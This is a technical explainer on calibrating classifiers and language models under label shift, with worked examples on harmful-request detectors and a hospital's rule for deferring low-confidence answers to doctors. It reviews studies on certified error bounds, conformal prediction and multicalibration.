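The older method uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to members of each class. In the example, the classifier flags 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. If a share $\pi$ of new requests are harmful, it should flag a share $0.9\pi + 0.1(1-\pi)$ of them. If it flags 26%, solving for $\pi$ gives a base rate of 20%.

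The other method is expectation-maximisation, or EM, which alternates between two steps:

1. Correct every score with the prior-odds formula, using the current estimate of the base rate.
2. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate.

Starting from 50% with the same requests, the estimate falls to 30.8%, 24.3%, 21.9% and 20.8%, and eventually settles at 20%, where the corrected probabilities agree with the base rate used to compute them.

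Both methods assume label shift and need a large enough sample of new cases. The confusion-matrix method also needs accurate error rates for each class, but it doesn't need calibrated scores. EM needs scores that are calibrated at the old base rate, but it uses the difference between a score of 0.60 and one of 0.99, which is lost in a confusion matrix if both scores lead to a flag.

Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on 500 artificial cases from each of two classes, then tested it on data with different base rates. When the true base rate was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7% with EM and 18.1% with the confusion matrix. When it was 90%, the averages were 85.6% and 80.9%. All four averages erred toward the 50% base rate used in training. On three medical datasets with a true base rate of 20%, the average estimates ranged from 18.0% to 24.8% with EM and from 21.5% to 31.3% with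 the confusion matrix.

EM works better after a more careful recalibration. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that temperature scaling leaves a systematic bias on CIFAR-10. The average predicted probability of a class differs from its true share even without any shift, which can lead EM to estimate a change in the base rate that didn't happen. Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds a separate constant for each class to remove this bias. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), EM with this kind of recalibration consistently beats two newer confusion-matrix methods.

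#### Rare classes

An estimate of the base rate that is off by a few points may be tolerable when the true rate is 20%, but it is useless when the true rate is 0.1%. In the worked example, the classifier flags 10.08% of requests in use, and nearly all of those are false alarms. The developer measured the false-alarm rate on 1,000 harmless requests, so the measured rate is typically off by about 1 point. If it came out at 9% instead of the true 10%, the estimated base rate would be 1.3%, which is 13 times too high, and a score of 0.90 would seem to mean an 11% chance that the request is harmful. A measured rate of 11% would give a negative estimate of the base rate. To reduce the typical error in the false-alarm rate to 0.05 points, the developer would need about 360,000 harmless test requests.

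#### Classes that look different

Suppose attackers learn to rephrase their requests, so that the classifier flags only 45% of the harmful ones instead of 90%. If 20% of requests are harmful, the classifier flags 17% of all requests, and the confusion-matrix method estimates a base rate of 8.75%. Harmful requests look rarer because they are harder to detect, so the correction would lower every score further.

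Wu and Resnick simulated what happens when a developer assumes the wrong kind of change. In one simulation, the mix of scores changed but the chance of belonging to the class at each score stayed the same, much as in covariate shift. The true base rate was 33%. A method that assumed label shift estimated 98% with a weak classifier, while a method with the right assumption estimated 33%. In a simulation of the reverse mistake, averaging the old calibrated probabilities under label shift gave 24% when the true rate was 60%.

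The wrong assumption caused smaller errors with a strong classifier. When the true rate was 60%, the estimate was 63% in the first situation and 53% in the second. If nearly every score is close to 0 or 1, the scores alone almost determine the base rate.

Wu and Resnick suggest asking whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. A customer who dislikes a product writes a negative review, so the opinion comes first and label shift is plausible. Whether other people find the review helpful depends on its text, so it is more plausible that the chance of a review being helpful stays the same at each score. Harmful requests don't fit neatly into either case. A person's intention shapes the request, but labelers often judge it by its wording, and attackers change their wording to avoid detection.

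### Seven systems under simulated label shift

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, measured how much label shift affects models that choose from a list of options. They tested three typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text: the commercial Jev and the open Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B. They also tested the two Qwen models on which the open ones are based, and trained two classifiers on labelled examples: a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model and a simple regression on word counts.

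The five datasets cover requests to digital assistants (CLINC150, with 150 classes, and HWU64, with 64), the sentiment of financial news (3 classes), hate speech (3 classes) and question types (6 classes). Their test sets have 500 to 4,500 examples.

To simulate a shift, Iqbal and colleagues drew new class proportions at random around the original ones, then sampled test examples with replacement to match. Each class kept the same pool of examples, so label shift held by construction. They made 200 random draws at each of three strengths of shift. At the strongest, a three-class dataset usually ends up with most of its examples in one class.

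Sampling with replacement raises ECE even without a shift, by 0.05 to 1.4 points. Iqbal and colleagues therefore compared each shifted sample with one that they had resampled at the original proportions. These are the average increases in ECE under the strongest shift, in points:

| System | CLINC150 | HWU64 | Financial news | Hate speech | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
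| Tev1-4B | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Nimble-9B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| DeBERTa | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Word counts | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

These increases are small next to some of the errors that existed before any shift. Jev's ECE on hate speech was already 27.9 points.

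Some individual shifts caused much larger changes than the averages, which matters because a developer faces one particular shift. Iqbal and colleagues also set a confidence threshold that accepted 80% of answers before the shift. Under moderate shifts, the error rate among Jev's accepted hate-speech answers fell by 0.9 points on average, but in the worst of the 200 draws it rose by 22 points.

The choice of shifts also affected a comparison between systems. On financial news, Jev's ECE rose by 1.7 points more than DeBERTa's over 50 preselected moderate shifts, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 2.5. Over 2,000 shifts, the average difference was 0.4 points. The 95% interval accounted for the limited number of test examples but not for the limited number of shifts, and the difference had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across shifts.

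#### Repeated calls to the same system

Jev runs on its provider's servers and doesn't always return the same probabilities for the same input. Iqbal and colleagues ran 500 examples from each dataset through it four times. Jev chose the same answer in 96.4% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the dataset, but returned the same full set of probabilities in only 19.4% to 87.4%.

On question types, its ECE ranged from 3.0 to 4.2 points over the four runs. That 1.2-point difference is half of Jev's increase under the strongest shift on the same dataset. A developer who ran the test once could have reported either figure. A bootstrap interval wouldn't show this variation between runs, because it resamples the saved answers from a single run. The developer has to repeat the calls and report how much the result varies.

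#### Which corrections helped

Iqbal and colleagues compared several corrections under moderate shift. The table gives the resulting ECE, in points, for some of the worst-calibrated cases:

| System and dataset | None | EM without labels | Temperature scaling | Bias-corrected scaling, then EM | True new base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, financial news | 10.7 | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Jev, hate speech | 27.1 | 25.4 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 18.3 |
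| Nimble-9B, financial news | 27.1 | 24.3 | 13.2 | 3.5 | 10.1 |
| DeBERTa, hate speech | 14.0 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 9.7 |

Both kinds of scaling used labelled examples from before the shift, 775 for financial news and 1,921 for hate speech. Bias-corrected scaling followed by EM beat even the prior-odds correction that used the true new base rates, because that correction started from the models' uncorrected probabilities and didn't fix their existing errors. The remaining errors of 3.5 and 3.8 points on financial news may be mostly noise. Iqbal and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins, but with three options the confidence in the chosen answer is at least 33%, so only ten bins can hold answers. If the 970 examples were spread evenly over those ten, a calibrated model with similar accuracy would show about as much error.

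EM also requires the old base rates, and the true rates don't always work best. Jev was not trained on these tasks, so Iqbal and colleagues used its average probability for each class on unlabelled examples from before the shift. For neutral financial news, this average was 41%, although 59.5% of the examples were neutral. When they used the true proportions instead, Jev's ECE rose to 17.2 points, compared with 10.7 points without any correction. Jev had given neutral news too little probability, and EM adjusted for this as if neutral news had become less common.

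Jev gave the right answer a probability of zero on 0.4% to 7% of test examples, and no correction to the odds can change a probability of zero. Its probabilities are also rounded to two decimals, which would matter for a rare class. If a classifier calibrated at 50% harmful rounded its scores to two decimals, a score of 1.00 could mean any probability from 99.5% to 100%. After correction to a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the same score could mean anything from 17% to 100%.

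### What top-answer ECE misses

Iqbal and colleagues computed ECE only from the confidence in each system's chosen answer. This measure can miss label shift completely. The classifier in the worked example answers either "harmful" or "harmless", always with 90% confidence. In use, it classifies 90% of requests correctly, so its ECE by this measure is zero. But its "harmful" answers are right 0.9% of the time and its "harmless" answers 99.99% of the time. Both kinds of answer fall in the same bin, so their errors cancel. Binning by the predicted probability of harm instead gives an ECE of 18 percentage points.

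A simulation by Iqbal and colleagues shows the same weakness with 150 classes. They started with calibrated probabilities and multiplied each class's probability by its own fixed random factor, so that the model favoured some classes over others. Top-answer ECE rose only from 1.0 to 1.2 points. The error in EM's estimates of the class proportions rose from 6.9% to 7.7%, measured as the share of cases that would have to change class for the estimated proportions to match the true ones. That is a modest loss, but the developer would have had almost no warning of it from the ECE.

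A developer who cares about one class should measure calibration for that class separately, by binning every case according to its predicted probability of belonging to the class.

### Test sets with extra harmful cases

Developers have a good reason to put so many harmful cases in a test. A random sample of 2,000 requests would contain about two harmful ones, and about 14% of such samples would contain none. With 1,000 harmful requests, the developer can measure a detection rate of 90% to within about 2 points. A random sample would need about a million labelled requests to reach the same precision.

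The extra harmful cases don't help measure the false-alarm rate, which largely determines what share of flagged requests are harmful when harm is rare. Suppose a better classifier detects 90% of harmful requests and flags one of the 1,000 harmless ones. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.003% to 0.56%. At a base rate of 1 harmful request in 1,000, between 14% and 97% of flagged requests would be harmful. With 100 false alarms among 100,000 harmless requests, that range narrows to between 43% and 53%.

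The developer can measure what share of flagged requests are harmful by running the classifier on ordinary traffic and labelling only the requests it flags. This takes little labelling, since the classifier would flag about 190 of every 100,000 requests. The measured share needs no correction for the base rate. The labels don't show how many harmful requests the classifier missed, so the developer still needs the enriched test to measure the detection rate.

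#### Choosing cases by score

A developer who doesn't know in advance which cases are harmful can instead use the classifier's scores to choose which cases to label. Wu and Resnick recommend labelling extra cases from score ranges that occur rarely. In one simulation, they labelled up to 200 cases from each tenth of the score range to estimate a base rate of 20%. The 95% interval ran from 19.9% to 20.9% with a strong classifier and from 18.3% to 21.2% with a weak one. A random sample of 2,000 would have given roughly 18% to 22%, so the weak classifier was only slightly better than random sampling. In another simulation, a strong classifier gave an interval of 23.6% to 24.7%, which missed the true rate of 23.1%.

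The right correction depends on whether the test set was chosen by label or by score. The prior-odds correction works for a set chosen by label, because the mix of examples within each class stays the same. In a set chosen by score, the share of harmful cases at each score is the same as in ordinary traffic, so that correction would make accurate scores wrong. The developer only has to weight each score range by how common it is in that traffic.

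#### What a report has to state

Readers can't work out a classifier's calibration error in use from a single ECE measured on an enriched test set. For example, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested Llama-Guard, a language model that screens chatbot responses, on responses from ten chatbots. Its ECE ranged from 10.5% to 49.4%, depending on the chatbot. The chatbots may have produced different shares of harmful responses, or harmful responses that looked different. Changing the prior odds corrects only for the first difference, and the ECE figures don't distinguish between the two.

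To let a reader undo the enrichment, a developer should report:

- whether they chose cases by label, by score or in some other way, and how many they took from each group;
- the scores for harmful and harmless cases separately, or at least the detection and false-alarm rates at the threshold in use;
- the base rate they expect in use, and how they estimated it;
- where the harmful cases came from, since requests that testers wrote may be easier to detect than those of real attackers.

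With the detection and false-alarm rates, a reader can work out what share of flags are correct at any base rate. In the original example, 0.9% of flags are correct at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and 8.3% are correct at 1 in 100. The last item on the list is the hardest to make up for if it is left out, because correcting for the base rate can't show how the classifier would score an attack that the test didn't include.

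## A rule for deferring to humans with a certified error rate

The safety argument for the hospital's system might include the claim that the hospital acts automatically on answers given with at least 95% confidence, and that at most 5% of those answers are wrong. This claim covers only answers that meet the threshold, whereas an ECE averages over all answers.

### Why a low ECE does not establish the claim

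Suppose the model answers 10,000 questions. It gives 200 of its answers 99% confidence, and all 200 are wrong. The other 9,800 have confidences below 95% and are perfectly calibrated. The ECE is 0.02 × 0.99, or about 0.02, which looks excellent, but every answer the hospital acts on is wrong. Measuring the ECE more precisely wouldn't reveal the problem, because the true ECE is about 0.02.

An ECE does put some limit on the error rate above a threshold, provided that no bin extends across the threshold. If a share $q$ of all answers are above it and their mean confidence is $c$, the error rate among them is at most

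$$(1 - c) + \frac{\text{ECE}}{q}.$$

In the worst case, all of the calibration error comes from overconfidence in the accepted answers. For an ECE of 0.02, the limits are:

| Share of answers accepted | Mean confidence 95% | Mean confidence 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 25% | 21% |
| 50% | 9% | 5% |
| 100% | 7% | 3% |

The ECE is therefore enough only if the hospital accepts a large share of answers and most of those answers have confidence well above 95%. Even then, the developer would need the true calibration error rather than an estimate.

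With ten equal-width bins, the top bin covers 90% to 100%, so it extends across the threshold. Suppose it holds 100 answers at 91% confidence, all of them right, and 100 at 99% confidence, of which 90 are right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the bin's gap is zero. But the hospital acts only on the answers at 99%, and 10% of those are wrong.

### Choosing a threshold from 200 questions

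A developer can measure the error rate above the threshold directly instead of using the ECE. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested a procedure for this on eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. Each model wrote the letter of its answer and a whole number for its confidence, which Shen divided by 100.

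Shen used 200 questions from each set to recalibrate the confidences and choose a threshold, and kept 1,271 ARC questions and 617 TruthfulQA questions for testing. Before the test, Shen found that the right option came first in all 817 TruthfulQA questions, and shuffled the options. Without shuffling, a model that always chose the first option would have had a perfect score, and the procedure could have certified it.

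#### Recalibration

Temperature scaling can't fix a model that is always more than 50% confident but right less than half the time, because it never moves a confidence across 50%. Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of the ARC questions correctly, so its ECE after temperature scaling had to be at least 24.5 points, and it was 26.2. Platt scaling, which adds a constant, reduced it to 3.0 points. But it kept every model's answers in the same order by confidence, so a threshold could select only the same sets of answers as before.

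#### The certificate

Shen considers each confidence level that appears among the 200 questions as a possible threshold. Suppose $n$ answers are at or above it and $k$ of them are wrong. The procedure computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true error rate, which is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate is $p$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is the error rate at which this chance is 5%.

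The models used about 20 different confidence levels on average. Testing 20 thresholds makes it more likely that one will look safe by chance, so Shen divides the 5% among them and uses $\delta = 0.0025$ for each. The procedure then picks the lowest threshold whose bound is within the chosen error limit, since that accepts the most answers. If no threshold qualifies, every question goes to a person.

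If the questions in use come from the same source as the 200, the procedure has at most a 5% chance of choosing a threshold with a true error rate above the limit. Unlike an ECE, this guarantee is about the answers the hospital would act on.

#### Results

With an error limit of 20%, three of the 22 combinations of model and question set received a threshold:

| Model and question set | Test questions accepted | Wrong among accepted |
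|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

Qwen2.5-3B on ARC had the lowest ECE after Platt scaling, 1.5 points, but received no threshold. It got a quarter of the questions wrong, and its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.554). Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA received a threshold despite a much higher ECE of 7.1 points.

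With a limit of 10%, no model received a threshold. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only about 8% of ARC questions, but the sample was too small to certify that its error rate was below the limit. With 20 possible thresholds, a rule that accepts all 200 answers passes only if at most eight (4%) are wrong, and a model with an 8% error rate will usually get about 16 wrong. Such a model would need roughly 2,000 questions for an even chance of passing.

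Chance also affects whether a model near the cutoff receives a threshold. Gemma3-12B was slightly more accurate on ARC than Qwen2.5-7B, at 89.2% against 87.9%, but only the Qwen model received a threshold. A 20% limit allows about 24 errors in 200, and a model with Gemma's accuracy would exceed that number in roughly a quarter of samples.

Shen's results also show why the hospital's claim has to specify whether it means stated or recalibrated confidence. On TruthfulQA, Platt scaling lowered a stated confidence of 100% from Qwen2.5-14B to 94%. If the hospital required 95% after recalibration, it would act on none of that model's answers. If it used stated confidence, it could accept many wrong ones. The model had stated more than 90% confidence in every answer that the certified rule accepted, and 14.2% of those were wrong.

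### Zero errors in 300 answers

The arithmetic is simplest when the developer has fixed the threshold in advance and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ accepted answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Three hundred accepted answers without an error therefore support a limit of 1%, and 3,000 support a limit of 0.1%. Each error raises the number of answers needed:

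| Errors found | For a 5% limit | For a 1% limit | For a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | about 10,500 |

These numbers count only accepted answers. If the rule accepts a tenth of the model's answers, the model has to answer about 590 questions to produce 59 accepted ones, though doctors need to label only those 59.

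The smallest test is a poor choice because even a good model often fails it. A model that is wrong 1% of the time gets through 59 answers without an error only about 55% of the time. If the developer plans for 208 answers and allows up to five errors, the same model passes about 98% of the time. The developer must choose the plan before seeing the results, because adding answers until the model passes would invalidate the 5%.

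If a developer chooses among 20 candidate thresholds using the same data that certifies the error rate, the number of error-free answers required for a 5% limit rises from 59 to 117. The developer can avoid this increase by choosing the threshold on one set of questions and checking it on a new one.

Wrong answer keys make very low limits impossible to demonstrate. If 1% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make about three errors in 300 answers. Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, had this problem with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH, a set of competition problems. On 35 of 1,300 questions, all 16 of the model's attempts agreed on an answer that the grader marked wrong. No confidence threshold could remove these answers, because the attempts were unanimous. At least 24 of the 35 answers were correct, such as −1/4 where the key had −0.25.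 With an error target of 2%, the method refused to answer any question in 18 of 20 trials.

### A different kind of guarantee

In a different method, Gu and colleagues have a model solve each problem 16 times. A separate scorer rates each solution, and better-rated solutions get more weight in a vote. The confidence is the winning answer's share of the weighted vote. They then choose a threshold with conformal risk control, a technique that limits an average error without assuming anything about the distribution of the scores.

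The limit applies to the share of all questions that the system both answers and gets wrong. For an error target $\alpha$ and $n$ labelled questions, the method picks the lowest threshold at which the number of such errors is at most

$$(n+1)\alpha - 1.$$

With 200 questions and a target of 5%, that allows nine errors.

This guarantee doesn't support the hospital's claim, because the error rate is a share of all questions, including those the system refuses. On MATH, with a target of 10%, a small Gemma model answered about 26% of the questions and was wrong on 8.1% of all the questions. It met the target, but about 31% of the answers it gave were wrong.

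The guarantee is also weaker than Shen's for a developer with one set of labels, because it holds only on average over many possible sets. With a 5% target on MATH, the Qwen3 model's measured error averaged 5.0% over 20 random splits of the data but exceeded 5% in nine of them.

### When the questions get harder

Both guarantees assume that the questions in use come from the same source as the labelled ones. Gu and colleagues tested what happens otherwise by choosing thresholds on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and using them on MATH. The target was 5% of all questions:

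| Model | Answered and wrong on MATH | Multiple of the target | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.3% | 0.9 | 7% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 15.0% | 3.0 | 23% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 34.1% | 6.8 | 38% |

MATH was harder than GSM8K, and Gemma's error rate without any filter was 4.6 times as high. Its wrong answers were also 1.7 times as likely to clear the threshold. When the threshold was transferred from MATH to GSM8K instead, Gemma answered no questions, which avoided errors but made the rule useless.

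Gu and colleagues attribute Qwen3-1.7B's good result to its similar accuracy on the two sets, about 74% on GSM8K and 72% on MATH. But their answer extractor sometimes kept a stray formatting tag, which made correct answers look wrong. Without the tag, the accuracies were 89% and 76%. The two sets looked equally hard for this model partly because of this grading error, so its result is weak evidence that the guarantee can still hold when the questions get harder.

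Shen found the same kind of failure between ARC and TruthfulQA. With thresholds chosen on ARC for a 20% limit, all five models in the comparison exceeded the limit on TruthfulQA. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 95.9% of the questions and got almost half of them wrong.

#### Twenty-five new labels

Gu and colleagues then chose new thresholds using labelled questions from the new set. With a target of 10%, 25 questions were enough to bring the average error below the target in every case. On MATH, R1-Qwen's error fell from 26.1% to 8.4%, and Gemma's fell from 40.9% to 6.1%. With its new threshold, however, Gemma answered only 19% of the questions.

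More labels didn't always lower the error. R1-Qwen's average error was 11.6% with 50 questions and 11.3% with 100, both slightly above the target. Rounding is part of the reason. The formula allows 1.6 errors in 25 questions, which in practice means one, or 4%, and 4.1 errors in 50, which means four, or 8%. The rule is therefore stricter with 25 questions. Chance in the 20 trials could explain the rest of the difference.

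As with the judges' 16 labels, 25 local cases can correct the hospital's threshold on average but can't show that it is safe. If one of the 25 answers is wrong, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 18%. The hospital could use the threshold provisionally, but it would need many more cases to certify an error limit of 5%.

### The same model with different settings

Post-training can change a model's calibration, and so can changing its settings without any training. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities, and the quantization, which reduces the precision of the model's stored numbers to save memory.

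Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one. For a multiple-choice question, it keeps every option whose probability is above a cutoff. The developer uses labelled questions to choose a cutoff so that the set contains the right option at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

The study used eight small models, four datasets and twelve combinations of settings. These are the results when the models ran with 4-bit numbers and a temperature of 0.5, averaged over the models:

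| Where the cutoff came from | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| The same settings | 90.2% | 91.2% |
| Other settings, average | 63.9% | 82.7% |
| Other settings, worst | 50.8% | 78.9% |

The cutoff failed, even though the questions and the trained models stayed the same, because lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the logits. Suppose the right option has a probability of 10% and a wrong one has 90%. With a cutoff of 5%, the set contains both. Doubling the logits squares the odds, so the right option's odds fall from 1:9 to 1:81, a probability of about 1.2%, and it drops out of the set.

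The hospital's rule would fail in the same way if it used token probabilities. With two options, every answer between 81% and 95% would pass the threshold, although the model would be no more likely to be right.

The damage varied widely between datasets and models. On a set of phone commands, the averages stayed within a few points of the target. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that either temperature or quantization alone can cause failures. The evidence for quantization is less clear, because the averages meant to isolate its effect include results from cutoffs chosen at other temperatures.

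A developer who can't keep the settings fixed can choose a cutoff for each combination of settings and use the most cautious one. In the study, this met the target again in nearly every case but made the answer sets larger. The hospital could similarly use the highest threshold, which would send more answers to doctors.

### Error rates within groups

An acceptable overall error rate can hide a dangerous error rate for one group of patients. Suppose the hospital checks 1,000 accepted answers. Of the 900 about adults, 27 are wrong, and of the 100 about children, 20 are wrong. The overall error rate is 4.7%, which is within the limit, but the rate for children is 20%.

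Multicalibration is a stricter form of calibration that requires confidence to match accuracy within each of several chosen groups, which may overlap. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, repeatedly find the group and confidence level where a correction would help most and move those confidences to the observed accuracy. They stop when the error in every group is within a tolerance.

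The tolerance is looser for smaller groups, so a developer worried about a rare kind of patient gets a weaker guarantee for those patients. If a group makes up a share $\mu$ of all cases, its average squared gap can be as large as $\alpha/\mu$, where $\alpha$ is now the overall tolerance. With $\alpha = 0.001$, a group with half of the cases can be off by about 4 points, while one with 1% can be off by about 32.

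Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a group. After calibration by topic, one set of computer security answers had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model had seriously considered several answers in its written reasoning and 90.6% when it hadn't, although average confidence was about 76% in both cases. Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on the reasoning, using ten yes-or-no questions such as whether the model expressed uncertainty or corrected itself.

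They also tried this on BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot responses that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model estimated the probability that each response was unsafe, and the researchers tested the corrected probabilities on 4,680 examples. For this task they also tried five extra questions about the model's safety reasoning. The topic errors in the table are average squared gaps:

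| Groups used for correction | Brier score | Average topic error | Worst topic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.166 | 0.047 | 0.552 |
| Topics | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| Topics and ten reasoning questions | 0.106 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Topics and fifteen reasoning questions | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 |

The version with fifteen questions has the best Brier score, and no version has a lower average topic error. But its worst topic error is 0.106, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 33 points, compared with 26 points for topics alone. A developer who reported only the averages would have called the change an improvement.

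The rise is uncertain. The standard errors of the two worst-topic figures are 0.017 and 0.023, and there was no rise with ten questions. Noise also inflates all the worst-topic figures. A topic with 1% of the examples would have about 47 responses spread across ten confidence bins, and chance alone would produce a squared error of about 0.02 to 0.03. The worst of many topics is probably one where chance added even more.

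To avoid this problem, the hospital can name the groups that matter before the test and collect enough accepted answers from each. If none of the answers is wrong, 59 are enough to certify an error rate of at most 5% for one group. To be 95% confident in that limit for ten groups together, the hospital needs 104 error-free answers from each, or 1,040 in total.

### What the safety argument still needs

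A certified error rate is one piece of evidence in a safety argument. Assurance 2.0, the method that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies to advanced AI, breaks a claim down into smaller ones and asks what evidence supports each. It then looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons why the argument might be wrong. For the hospital, the breakdown might look like this:

| What has to be true | Possible evidence | Remaining doubt |
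|---|---|---|
| The rule meets the 5% limit on cases like those in the test | Labelled answers and an upper bound | An unusually lucky sample |
| The labels are correct | Two doctors label the cases independently | Both doctors share an outdated belief |
| Patients in use resemble those in the test | A test sample from the hospital's own records | A new guideline, or a change in how common a disease is |
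| The system in use is the one tested | Records of the version, prompt and settings | The provider changes something without notice |
| No important group has a much higher error rate | A separate bound for each group | A group that nobody thought of |
| Doctors handle the remaining questions safely | Data on workload and response times | Doctors become overloaded |
| A 5% error rate is acceptable | An analysis of the harm that errors cause | The errors are concentrated in the most serious cases |

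The calibration test mainly supports the first row. No amount of test data can settle the last row, because it depends on the consequences of errors. If the hospital acts on 10,000 answers a year, a 5% error rate means 500 wrong ones. Feakins and colleagues say a safety case has to show that a system is "acceptably safe", so someone has to justify why the risk is acceptable.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also shows how quickly doubts add up. It examines part of an argument about cyber misuse with seven components, all of which have to hold. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole would be only about 70%.

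The hospital's table also has seven rows. Raising the statistical confidence in the first row from 95% to 99.3% takes only 97 error-free answers instead of 59. Justifying 99.3% confidence that next year's patients will resemble last year's would be much harder. Multiplying the two percentages gives only a rough guide, because the statistical one describes how often the testing procedure works and the other is a judgment about one future event.

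The paper suggests that developers prioritize doubts by how likely each one is to be justified, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. On that basis, the hospital should probably use its next hundred labels on recent patients rather than on more questions from the original test. The paper also recommends that people outside the company look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

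When separate lines of evidence support the same claim, we may need less confidence in each. The hospital could have doctors check 100 randomly chosen accepted answers every month and suspend the rule if ten or more are wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the check would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate rose to 15%, one month's check would detect it about 94% of the time.

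### Rewriting the claim

Suppose the developer fixes the threshold at 95% recalibrated confidence and runs the model on every question the hospital receives from January to March. The rule would accept 400 answers, and doctors check all of them. Ten of the 370 answers about adults are wrong, and none of the 30 about children are.

The developer planned from the start to test the two groups separately, and uses a 97.5% bound for each to be 95% confident in both. The upper bound is about 4.9% for adults and 11.6% for children. The perfect record for children is therefore weaker evidence than the ten errors for adults, and the hospital should keep sending children's cases to a doctor. The evidence supports this version of the claim:

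> The hospital acts automatically on an answer about an adult patient if the model's recalibrated confidence in the answer is at least 95% and the model version, prompt and settings are the ones tested. For patients and medical guidelines like those from January to March, there is at least 95% statistical confidence that at most 5% of these answers are wrong, as judged by the hospital's doctors. All other questions go to a doctor. The hospital suspends the rule if the model, its settings or the relevant guidelines change, or if ten or more answers in a monthly check of 100 are wrong.
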